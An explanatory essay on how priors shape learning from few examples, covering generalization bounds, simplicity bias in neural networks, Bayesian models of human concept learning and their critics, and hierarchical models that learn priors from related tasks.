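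The prior can matter a lot when choosing a prompt, the instruction given to a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that with few examples, uninformative priors over prompts can give useless guarantees, and it uses more informative ones. For a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, if all 10^100 possible prompts are equally probable, the formula gives 2,333 examples. Most of these prompts are gibberish. If the prior came from a language model that gave each token of a sensible prompt a probability of 1/20, the formula would give 630 examples for that prompt.

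The learner has to fix the prior before seeing the data. Ebtekar and colleagues built their family of odd cubic rules from a formula they had already fitted to the three observations. They point out that one could go further and choose a hypothesis space containing only that formula. Then ln|H| would be zero, and the theorem's guarantee would look excellent but be worthless, because the observations would be used both to choose the hypothesis space and to test the rule.

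Real data are noisy, so often no sensible rule fits perfectly. Wilson gives a version of the bound for this case:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Because of the square root, more data is needed. For the rule with probability 2^−10, keeping the true error within 0.1 of the training error now takes 497 examples. But as Wilson stresses, the bound holds for any prior, even one that excludes the truth. An unsuitable prior weakens the guarantee but leaves it true, whereas in the coin example an unsuitable prior made the estimate itself worse.

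All these bounds assume that the examples come independently from one unchanging source. Ebtekar and colleagues use another bound that holds for any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. A Bayesian learner averages the forecasts of many predictors, each with a prior weight. The average assigns any sequence at least w times the probability that a predictor with weight w assigns it. If loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to what happened, the learner's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log(1/w). For a weight of 2^−10, this limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

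### Bounds for a spread of rules

Often many rules fit about equally well, and a learner can spread its bets over them. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to such a learner. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) states a standard one, due to McAllester and tightened by Maurer. For error rates it is

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

P is the prior, and Q is the learner's distribution over rules after training. Both averages are over rules drawn from Q. The number of examples is n, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q. It measures how far the learner has moved from its prior and is zero if Q and P are the same.

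If Q puts all its weight on one rule, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same term that the earlier bounds use for a single rule. Spreading the weight lowers the divergence. Suppose the prior is equal over 2^20 rules and 2^10 of them fit the data perfectly. Putting all the weight on one of these gives a divergence of 20 bits, but spreading Q evenly over all of them gives only 10, because the learner no longer has to single out one fitting rule. With 1,000 examples, the square-root term falls from 0.102 to 0.084. Neural networks can benefit in the same way when many settings of the weights perform about equally well.

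The terms "prior" and "posterior" are used rather loosely here. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) says that McAllester chose the terminology because P and Q resembled the Bayesian prior and posterior. The learner may never use P, and Q may come from any training method.

Even so, *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) shows an exact link to Bayes' rule. A related bound, due to Catoni, is lowest for the Q that minimizes n times the average training loss plus the divergence from the prior. This Q gives each rule a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−n × average training loss). If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule gives to each observation, the exponential factor is the likelihood, and Q is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. By this measure, Bayesian updating is therefore the best compromise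 between fitting the data and staying close to the prior.

### What no free lunch rules out

These guarantees are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learner does better than chance on unseen cases, averaged over all possible problems. In the setting that Mingard and colleagues studied, there are 2^128 functions from seven yes/no inputs to a yes/no output. If the prior treats them all equally, the formula gives 918 random examples to reach 10% error. There are only 128 possible inputs, so by then the learner has almost certainly seen nearly all of them, and the guarantee amounts to memorization. With a hypothesis space of 2^20 functions, 169 examples are enough, but that space contains just one in 2^108 of all the functions. On nearly every other problem, the learner would find that none of its functions fits.

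The theorem shows that no learner beats the others on average when every conceivable problem counts equally, so a strong preference for simple functions, a weak one and random guessing all perform equally well by that measure. One learner can still be much better than another on the problems people actually have.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to the equal weighting because it implies from the outset that training data are no evidence about other cases. A counting argument also makes it hard to believe that real problems come from a uniform draw. There are few short descriptions, so fewer than one in 2^100 of all possible labelings of a dataset has a description more than 100 bits shorter than the plain list of labels. Labels that compress by much more than that almost certainly were not drawn uniformly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*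 argues that real problems share much structure and that neural networks have biases that suit it, though expecting the next problem to share that structure still requires a prior.

### Whether networks already have a good prior

Neural networks can fit almost any labels on their training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Popular networks still fitted them almost perfectly, although the labels had no relation to the images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also predicted the labels of new images well. Their hypothesis space is clearly too large for a bound based on its size to explain this success on new images, so the explanation has to involve which of the functions that fit the data they tend to learn.

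Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their 2025 study, tested whether such a preference can replace a restriction. They trained learners on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. For a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit, the error rose linearly with the limit. The finite-class bound predicts this, since ln|H| also grows linearly with the limit. For a network with a strong simplicity bias, raising the limit beyond the complexity of the true function made little difference. As complexity rises, the probability of each function in the network's prior falls about as fast as the number of functions grows, so the complicated functions never outweigh the simple ones.

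This bias has several proposed sources. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that in wide networks, a disproportionate share of weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small, as weight decay does, acts as a strong prior for functions that short programs can compute.

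With the weighted bound, such a bias can guarantee a limit on a large network's error. To calculate the limit, one trains the network, compresses it, and uses the size of the compressed file in place of log(1/P(h)). Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained an error bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so under Wilson's formula even a network that makes no training errors must compress to about 500 bytes to reach that bound. After training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do.

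Early bounds of this kind for language models treated each document as one example. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), these bounds required compressing a model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance. Later bounds treat each token as an example. *Requential Coding* (2026) encodes distilled copies of models so compactly that, with the training text fixed at 2 billion tokens, larger models have better bounds as well as lower measured loss on new text.

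Sterkenburg and colleagues do not accept that this explains why networks generalize. The classical theorems give stronger guarantees for smaller hypothesis spaces, whether or not their members are simple, so a set of 361 odd cubics gets the same guarantee as 361 straight lines. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of a single trained network, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this to generalization in the same way. Compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the data. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the model. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, yet can match any yes/no labeling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

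Wilson answers that in the experiment with random labels, compression bounds give meaningful guarantees for networks trained on real labels but not for those trained on random ones. This is an advantage over bounds that depend only on the size of the hypothesis space. But a compression bound gives a guarantee only after training has produced a compressible network, so Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that it does not explain why real data make this possible.

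A network's implicit prior also seems to be weakest where people do best, with very few examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, separated the bias of the architecture from that of the training algorithm. They took small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how well a typical network does on new images if it fits the training images perfectly but has otherwise random weights. They compared this with networks trained in the usual way, by small adjustments that reduce the error (gradient descent). The results for their basic network on handwritten digits were:

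| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

With three examples of each digit, the architecture alone gave less than half the accuracy of ordinary training. By interpolation, random networks would need roughly 200 images to match the accuracy that training reached with 30. The gap generally narrowed with more data, although in one of the three architectures it widened again between 300 and 600 images. Wilson had argued that the training algorithm matters little, citing an experiment in which randomly sampled networks did about as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues cite later work that attributes this result to poor initialization and scaling of the loss. Their own networks are tiny and unusual, so the exact figures may not hold for large ones.

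Even a learner with a perfect preference for simplicity needs more examples when the right rule takes longer to describe. By the weighted bound, a rule with a million-bit description needs about seven million examples at 10% error. Background knowledge can shorten the description. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, a reader who has memorized *Hamlet* needs only the words "Text of Hamlet", while a reader new to the play needs the full text. They therefore measure simplicity relative to everything a learner already has, including old data and trained weights. They also consider an ideal learner that averages over all possible programs, which no real computer can do, and prove that a rival can predict substantially better only if the rival's code already contains extra information about the data.

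## How a few examples change beliefs

When a learner compares just two hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes a shorter form. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. An observation that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds between them unchanged, however surprising it is. In the dark lamp example, the ratio for each failed bulb was 20 to 1 in favor of faulty wiring.

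Examples that contradict a hypothesis are the most decisive. But a learner can also learn a lot from examples that fit every hypothesis it is considering, if some hypotheses make those examples more probable than others do.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied such examples with a guessing game. A short computer program accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees one or more numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, then rates how likely the program is to accept each of 30 other numbers.

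Suppose the first example is 16. "Powers of two" covers six numbers in this range (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and "even numbers" covers 50. If the example is a random pick from the concept, its probability is 1/6 under the first hypothesis and 1/50 under the second, so it favors powers of two by a factor of 50/6, or about 8.3. The next three examples are 8, 2 and 64. Each multiplies the total by the same factor, so the four examples together favor powers of two by a factor of about 4,800, even though they fit both hypotheses. If the program accepted every even number, four random picks would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

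Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. A hypothesis that covers |h| numbers gives n fitting examples a probability of (1/|h|)^n, so narrow hypotheses gain on broad ones with every example that fits both. Even a player who starts out thinking "even numbers" ten times as probable as "powers of two" soon changes her mind:

| Examples seen | Factor in favor of powers of two | Probability of powers of two |
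|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 8.3 | 45% |
| 2 | 69 | 87% |
| 3 | 579 | 98% |
| 4 | 4,823 | 99.8% |

A learner who uses the size principle also needs a prior that favors some sets over others. The set that contains only 16, 8, 2 and 64 is smaller than the set of powers of two, so the size principle favors it by a factor of (6/4)^4, or about 5. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that a learner who gives every possible set the same prior will always prefer the set containing only the examples it has seen, and so will never generalize.

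Tenenbaum's model of the game has 5,083 hypotheses. Of these, 5,050 are intervals, such as "between 16 and 23", and the other 33 are mathematical properties, such as being odd, a square or a multiple of ten. Each group gets half the prior probability, so a single mathematical property starts with about 1.5% and an average interval with about 0.01%. To predict whether the program accepts a new number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that include it.

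The eight people who played gave answers similar to the model's. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers about equally likely, with slightly higher ratings for 8 than for 9 and for 17 than for 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers within two or three of the examples and were more doubtful about numbers further away. The size principle explains why these examples left them less certain than the powers of two did. The interval from 16 to 23 holds eight numbers and the interval from 15 to 24 holds ten, so four examples favor the narrower one by a factor of only 2.4, and many similar intervals remain plausible.

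The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle, which only checked whether each hypothesis fitted the examples, accounted for 74%. A version that kept the size principle but used only the narrowest fitting hypothesis, instead of averaging, accounted for 47%. The study had only eight players, and Tenenbaum's model had two adjustable numbers in its prior, but the two simpler versions failed in different cases. The version without the size principle did well after one example and badly after four, while the version without averaging did well only when a single rule stood out.

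### One Dalmatian or three

A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog" has to work out whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of one or three objects with an invented name such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 test photographs. The three examples were three Dalmatians, three different dogs or three different animals, with matching sets for vegetables and vehicles.

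They also ran two experiments with toys, each with 36 three- and four-year-olds. In the second, the experimenter named the toy three times for children who saw only one example, so that they heard the word as often as children who saw three. The results below are for the students and the children in this second experiment, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The children saw terriers where the students saw Dalmatians.

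| Examples | Students who chose other dogs | Students who chose other animals | Children who chose other dogs | Children who chose other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian (or terrier) | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians (or terriers) | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

After seeing two more Dalmatians called feps, both groups were far less willing to call other dogs feps, even though the new examples ruled out no meaning that the first had left open. Three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if "fep" meant any dog. A learner that only tracks which features occur with the word would miss this coincidence, because every Dalmatian is also a dog, so both features accompany the word 100% of the time.

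The first experiment with children gave weaker results. Three narrow examples reduced how often children chose other dogs, from 31% to 13%, but three different dogs raised it only to 47%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Xu and Tenenbaum suspect that choosing freely among 24 toys was too demanding, and in the later experiment they asked about ten toys one at a time.

The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the answers. Its hypotheses came from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were, and its prior favored groups that stood out clearly from their neighbors. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the students' answers, which rose to 0.99 when they made everyday categories such as "dog" ten times as probable as before, a figure they chose to fit the data. The extra preference did not improve the fit to the children's answers, so adults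 may have acquired it through experience with words.

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the factor of ten was fitted and the students rated similarity after the naming task, with instructions to consider the aspects of the objects that had mattered to them in that task. The fall from 76% to 16% doesn't depend on the fitted factor or the ratings. A Bayesian learner that treats the examples as random picks will narrow its guess under almost any prior over nested categories.

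### Where the examples come from

The size principle applies only if the examples are drawn at random from the concept. Suppose that after seeing 16, the player of the number game chooses 8, 2 and 64 herself and asks whether the program accepts them. Both "powers of two" and "even numbers" predict a "yes" each time, so each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. The total factor in favor of "powers of two" stays at 8.3 instead of growing to 4,800. She would learn more by asking about 10, because either answer would eliminate one of the two hypotheses.

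Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people make this distinction. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, she named only the first, and the child earned a sticker for correctly pointing out two more. Children chose objects much like the first, so they ended up with essentially the same three labeled examples. Preschoolers and adults restricted the word to the narrow category when the experimenter picked all three examples, but extended it to the broader category when they picked the other two themselves.

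The same three examples can be more or less informative, depending on what the learner knows about where they came from. If someone collected the examples because they were alike, a learner that applies the size principle will settle on too narrow a concept.

### Predicting how long things last

These experiments used invented words and number rules. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked whether people also have accurate priors about ordinary life. Two groups of undergraduates (208 and 142 people) answered questions such as how much a film will earn in total if it has earned $10 million so far, or how long a man will live if he is now 18. Each student answered one question on each of five topics.

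The model uses the size principle again. If a man lives to age T, and one is equally likely to meet him at any point in his life, the probability of meeting him at a particular age is proportional to 1/T. The prior is the actual distribution of totals, which the researchers took from records that included 5,302 films and 126 pharaohs. The model's prediction is the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to fall above or below.

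The best way to predict depends on the shape of the prior. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve around 75 years, so the prediction for a young man is about 75, and the prediction for a man of 96 is only slightly more than 96. Film earnings follow a *power law*, in which most totals are small and a few are enormous. The prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ), where γ sets how rare the large totals are. Once a film has earned t, the probability that its total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the median:

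prediction = 2^(1/γ) × t

The best prediction for a film's total earnings is about 1.5 times what it has earned so far, so a film that has earned $40 million should reach about $60 million. The reigns of pharaohs follow a third shape, the *Erlang distribution*, for which the best prediction adds a fixed number of years to the reign so far.

The students' median answers followed the right pattern for each topic. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe the answers as indistinguishable from the model's predictions for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives, and as close to the predictions for cake baking times. The researchers had to drop a question about marriages because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last forever.

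The students' predictions for pharaohs followed the right pattern but were too high. Historical records imply adding about 6.5 years to the reign so far. Another 35 students, asked how long a typical pharaoh reigned, gave a median answer of 30 years, which implies adding about 12.4. A model with this mistaken prior closely matched the first group's predictions. The students seem to have known roughly how reign lengths are distributed, but not how short life was in ancient Egypt.

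In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a paper that reuses the original title, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) ask whether the medians are accurate because individuals are, or because many answers were combined. Each median combined about 25 to 40 answers, and a crowd can be accurate even if each member remembers only a few films.

### Updating when the world changes

In all these cases the hidden rule or total stays the same while the evidence comes in, so a Bayesian learner can multiply its prior by the likelihood of each observation in any order and get the same result. Eighty heads followed by twenty tails lead to the same posterior as the same hundred tosses in any other order.

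If someone may have swapped the coin, the order matters a great deal. Suppose a learner has seen 80 heads in 100 tosses and estimates the rate of heads by the raw frequency. Someone then substitutes a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After m more tosses the estimate will average

(80 + 0.2m) / (100 + m)

The learner's estimate takes 100 tosses of the new coin to fall to 0.5. If the learner had seen 1,000 tosses of the old coin, it would take 1,000 tosses of the new one. The old data act like a prior that gets stronger with every toss, so the learner adapts more slowly as it grows more confident.

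This learner's hypothesis space doesn't include a swap. To add one, suppose that there are two possible coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, and that before each toss there is a 1% chance that someone exchanges them. If p is the probability that the 80% coin was in use for the last toss, the probability that it will be in use for the next is

0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

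The learner calculates this before every toss and then updates as usual, multiplying the odds on the 80% coin by 4 after heads and dividing them by 4 after tails. A learner that ignores swaps goes from even odds to about a trillion to one after twenty heads in a row, and then needs twenty tails to return to even odds. For the learner that allows for swaps, the probability of the 80% coin levels off at 98.7% before each toss during the run of heads, and three tails in a row then reduce it to 49%.

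This flexibility has drawbacks. Even if nobody touches the coin, any given three tosses have a 1-in-125 chance of all being tails, and the learner may then wrongly change its mind. It can also never be more than 99% sure which coin comes next. If it assumed a 50% chance of a swap before every toss, it would return to even odds each time and learn nothing from past tosses. The best swap probability to assume depends on how often swaps happen, which a learner may have to estimate from earlier experience.

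A common shortcut for estimating a changing rate is to shrink the old counts of heads and tails by a fixed percentage before adding each new toss. If the counts shrink by 5% each time, the average estimate falls below 0.5 within 14 tosses of the change from 80% to 20%, however long the learner watched the old coin. But if the coin never changes, the estimate will never be more accurate than a plain average of 39 tosses. A learner that expects change needs fewer examples to adjust after a change, but learns less from a long run of data from a stable source.

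### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, accuse Bayesian modelers of choosing tasks that people happen to do well. In one study, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall. Their answers closely matched the predictions of a model that combined correct Newtonian physics with small errors in perceiving the blocks' positions. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which depend on the same principles of weight and leverage. It predicted that people would always answer correctly, but children and many untrained adults often get these problems wrong, for example by counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

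Marcus and Davis also complain that modelers can choose a model's assumptions after seeing the data. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study, students were told the line number of a friend's favorite line in a poem and asked to predict the poem's length. The model assumed that any line was equally likely to be the favorite. Marcus and Davis found a collection of people's favorite passages, most of which were first or last lines, and a model that used this information made very different predictions. The film question has the same problem, because big films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody ever heard that it had earned only $10 million so far. Accounting for this would lower the best predictions, and the students' answers would then be too high.

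This is strictly a problem with the likelihood, although Marcus and Davis present it as one with priors. The distribution of film totals stays the same, and only the chance of hearing a particular figure changes. Marcus and Davis also object to how the study plotted poem lengths. A poem whose 67th line someone quotes must have at least 67 lines, so even a poor prediction of the total looks fairly good. When they plotted the number of lines remaining, the fit was visibly looser.

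Marcus and Davis had called one model's rule for turning probabilities into choices arbitrary, and Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied for the modelers in *Relevant and Robust*. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis concede that the modelers had used that rule consistently throughout their work on communication. But models of other tasks use other rules, such as taking the median or the most probable answer, and Marcus and Davis still see no principle for choosing among them. They also reanalyzed a model of how infants reason about squeaky toys. The original model has four hypotheses, but they count 43 that are about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could build with equal justification.

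Bowers and Davis (2012) call many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories", because a modeler with enough freedom to choose assumptions can make almost any behavior look optimal. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) answer that the framework is a way to generate hypotheses to test, and that using it does not imply that people are optimal or that any particular mental process occurs. They agree that an argument for optimality, like the one in the everyday-prediction study, needs strong constraints on the model. Bowers and Davis reply that in practice researchers do treat a model's success as evidence of optimality.

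Some modelers have since partly conceded this point. Frank (2013) acknowledges that many people find optimality claims unfalsifiable, because researchers rarely specify the problem and the model's assumptions independently. *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015) discusses a proposal by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers to give up the claim of optimality and use Bayesian models to describe how people reason. The proposal is sensible, but it makes a good fit less informative. If a modeler can adjust the prior until the model matches people's answers, the match is no evidence that people's priors are accurate.

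No set of answers to the film question can determine people's prior on its own, because the answers also depend on how people think the earnings figure was chosen. Suppose they multiply a film's earnings so far by 1.5 to predict its total. If they treat the figure as a random point in the film's run, their prior must have γ = 1.71. But they might instead assume that somebody picked the figure without regard to the film, as the experimenters in fact did. In that case they learn only that the total is at least that large, and the probability that it exceeds x is (t/x)^(γ−1), where t is the earnings so far. The same multiplier then implies γ = 2.71, a prior in which big hits are much rarer.

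Researchers can get around this by measuring the prior separately, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did when they asked other students about pharaohs. But for telephone waiting times they fitted the prior to the predictions, so the good match there doesn't test anything. Researchers can also keep the prior the same and change only the evidence. The children who picked their own feps had no reason to start with different beliefs about words from those whose teacher picked them. The difference in their answers is therefore good evidence that they took the source of the examples into account, whatever their priors were.

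## How priors are learned from earlier experience

The students who predicted film earnings so well presumably learned their prior from years of hearing about films. A small dataset often suffices because the learner has already seen a much larger one. A *hierarchical model* describes this process by learning the prior for each new task from earlier related tasks.

### Bags of marbles

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. She then draws one black marble from a new bag in the stack and concludes that the other marbles in that bag are black too. One marble would normally be weak evidence about a whole bag, but she has learned that each bag in the stack holds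 marbles of a single color. Goodman called this kind of general knowledge an *overhypothesis*, because it determines which hypotheses about the next bag are worth considering.

With two colors, the model has two lines, where "~" means "is a random draw from":

θᵢ ~ Beta(αβ, α(1 − β))

kᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the share of black marbles in bag i, and kᵢ is the number of black ones among nᵢ marbles from that bag. β is the average share of black across the stack. α is the prior strength, in imaginary marbles, so a small α means that each bag is nearly all one color. After k black marbles in n draws from a bag, the probability that the next is black is the same formula as for the coin:

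(k + αβ) / (n + α)

| Level | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ, the colors in each bag | Marbles from that bag, plus level 2 |
| 2 | α and β, what bags in this stack are like | All the bags together |
| 3 | A broad prior over α and β | The modeler fixes it in advance |

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, drawing one black marble from a new bag gives a probability of 0.75 that the next is black. With α = 0.01 and the same β, the probability is 0.995. Kemp and colleagues gave their model twenty observations from each of twenty groups. Ten groups were all one color and ten were all the other. After a single draw from a new group, the model estimated that 99% of the group had that color. A model with α fixed at 1 and β at 0.5 could not learn from the earlier groups, and its estimate was 75%.

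The evidence about α comes from whether marbles from the same bag match. If the stack is half black overall, the first marble from a bag is black half the time whatever α is, so it carries no information about α. The second marble matches the first with probability 0.95 if α is 0.1, and 0.75 if α is 1. Matching pairs from 32 bags therefore favor the smaller α by a factor of about 2,200, while 64 marbles from only two uniform bags favor it by a factor of about 17. In the model's simulations, too, a learner given a fixed number of marbles learns the overhypothesis best by seeing two from each of as many bags as possible.

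To predict a new bag, the learner averages over the values of α and β that remain plausible:

p(θ_new | data) = ∫ p(θ_new | α, β) p(α, β | data) dα dβ

*Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets* (2026) uses the same construction for systems that change over time and calls this distribution the learned prior.

### The shape bias

By the age of two, children expect objects with the same name to have the same shape, even if their colors and textures differ. This *shape bias* lets them extend a new noun after one example. Smith and colleagues taught it to 17-month-olds in a 2002 experiment that Kemp and colleagues modeled. For eight weeks, the children played with objects from four invented categories. The two objects in each category had the same name and shape but differed in everything else. The researchers then showed each child an object from a new category and asked for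 another of the same kind, offering one match in shape, one in texture and one in color. The children chose the shape match 70% of the time in one experiment and 65% in a second, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They also began to use more object names at home.

Given the same eight objects, Kemp and colleagues' model also favored the shape match. The model predicts that the training should work without names as long as children can tell which objects belong together, but children who heard no names didn't carry the preference for shape over to new categories. They may not have realized that each pair was a category.

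Training can produce biases other than a preference for shape. *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that infants can learn to extend nouns by what objects do, and that by 19 months they apply this to new words. The trained infants' vocabulary grew no faster than a control group's, but the control group already preferred shape.

Neural networks have had mixed results. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found a shape bias after as few as three examples of each of four categories. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small language models on sentences about invented objects whose names went with their shapes. After one sentence about a new object, the models ranked its shape higher, but they did so equally when asked about a different new noun, so they had not learned that the shape belonged to the name. Cacioli's main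 test is less informative because it used a noun that the models had never seen described, so no learner could know the shape.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians use the same model to estimate many similar quantities at once. Suppose five basketball players take ten free throws each and make 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2. Estimating each player separately gives the best player 80%, while treating them all as equally good gives everyone 50%. *Partial pooling* produces estimates between these two extremes, and the data determine how far the estimates move toward 50%.

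The average is 5 and the variance of the five scores is 5. If all the players were equally good, luck alone would produce a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If instead their true rates follow a Beta prior with mean 0.5 and strength s, the expected variance is

2.5 × (10 + s) / (s + 1)

Setting this to 5 gives s = 8, so each player's estimate is (k + 4)/18, or 67%, 56%, 50%, 44% and 33%. If the fitted prior is right, its strength of 8 makes it worth eight extra throws per player, by the earlier result on coins.

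This shortcut is called *empirical Bayes*. It picks the single best-fitting prior and treats it as known, whereas a full hierarchical model averages over all the plausible priors. The difference matters when there are few groups. If the players had made 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4, the variance would have been 0.5, less than luck alone would normally produce. The best-fitting strength would then be infinite, and all five players would get the same estimate on the basis of only fifty throws. The problem fades with more data. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a class of counting problems, a learner can start from a suitable broad prior and do almost as well as one that knows the true distribution. The learner's excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

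Pooling makes estimates worse when the tasks are not alike. If a professional who makes 95% of her throws joins these five players, and the coach applies the prior learned from the five to her, her estimate after ten throws will average 75%. The mean squared error of that estimate is almost nine times that of her raw score.

A mixed group also produces a vague prior. Suppose half the players are beginners who make 20% of their throws and half are professionals who make 90%. The Beta prior with the same mean and variance has a strength of about one throw. If a player known to be a beginner makes her first throw, this prior gives an estimate of 77% for her success rate, while a prior learned from beginners alone would keep the estimate near 20%.

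Kemp and colleagues deal with this by letting the model sort categories into kinds, each with its own α and β. The model infers the number of kinds, with a prior that favors few. Given two examples from each of two solid-object categories and two substance categories, it learned to extend the names of solid objects by shape and the names of substances by material.

### Priors over a network's weights

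Nobody knows what a plausible weight in a neural network looks like, so the usual prior is a bell curve centered on zero, chosen for mathematical convenience. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) instead learn the prior from a collection of related datasets. A second network turns each dataset into an approximate posterior over the main network's weights. Training adjusts both the second network and the prior so that the posterior is accurate and predicts held-out points well.

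When the prior was learned from datasets of random sawtooth curves, networks drawn from it produced sawtooth curves before being fitted to any data. On four problems, including predicting rainfall in Switzerland from observations only in the surrounding area, the learned prior almost always gave better predictions than the standard one. But results still varied a good deal with the method used to approximate the posterior, so a good prior did not make up for a poor approximation.

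A prior learned from only a few datasets can overfit them. In one test, models were trained on one dataset of male abalone (a shellfish) and one of females, then had to predict the ages of infant abalone. A fully learned prior overfitted, and the best version learned 80% of the prior and kept the rest at standard values. In another test, with ten training datasets on cell development, the best version learned half of the prior. Rochussen and Fortuin have no solution for cases with only one dataset.

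*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) uses related datasets as the prior instead of writing down a prior over weights. The user puts them into the network's input next to the new dataset.

### Hiding what players know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much prior knowledge helps people by preventing them from using it. They built a simple platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that kept the layout and rules but redrew the graphics to hide different kinds of information. A few other versions changed the ladders, the direction of gravity or the controls. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

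| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As "empty space", and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| As "plain blocks", with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
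| All of this visual knowledge hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the controls raised the time to about 3 minutes. The last row probably understates the difficulty, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is the general one that distinct objects are worth investigating, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. They found that knowing what a key or a spike is matters less. The evidence for ranking the first prior above the second is mainly the number of player deaths, since the times are nearly equal. Each of these two priors was also hidden in a game that had already been changed in another way, so the fair comparison is the time each step added. Hiding which things are objects added 3.4 minutes, and hiding similarity added 2.9.

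To check whether the redrawn games were just harder to see, the researchers trained a reward-driven program on a smaller game, which it needed about 4 million actions to finish. Hiding objects, their meanings or the platforms made no significant difference to the program. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its convolutional network has a similarity prior built in.

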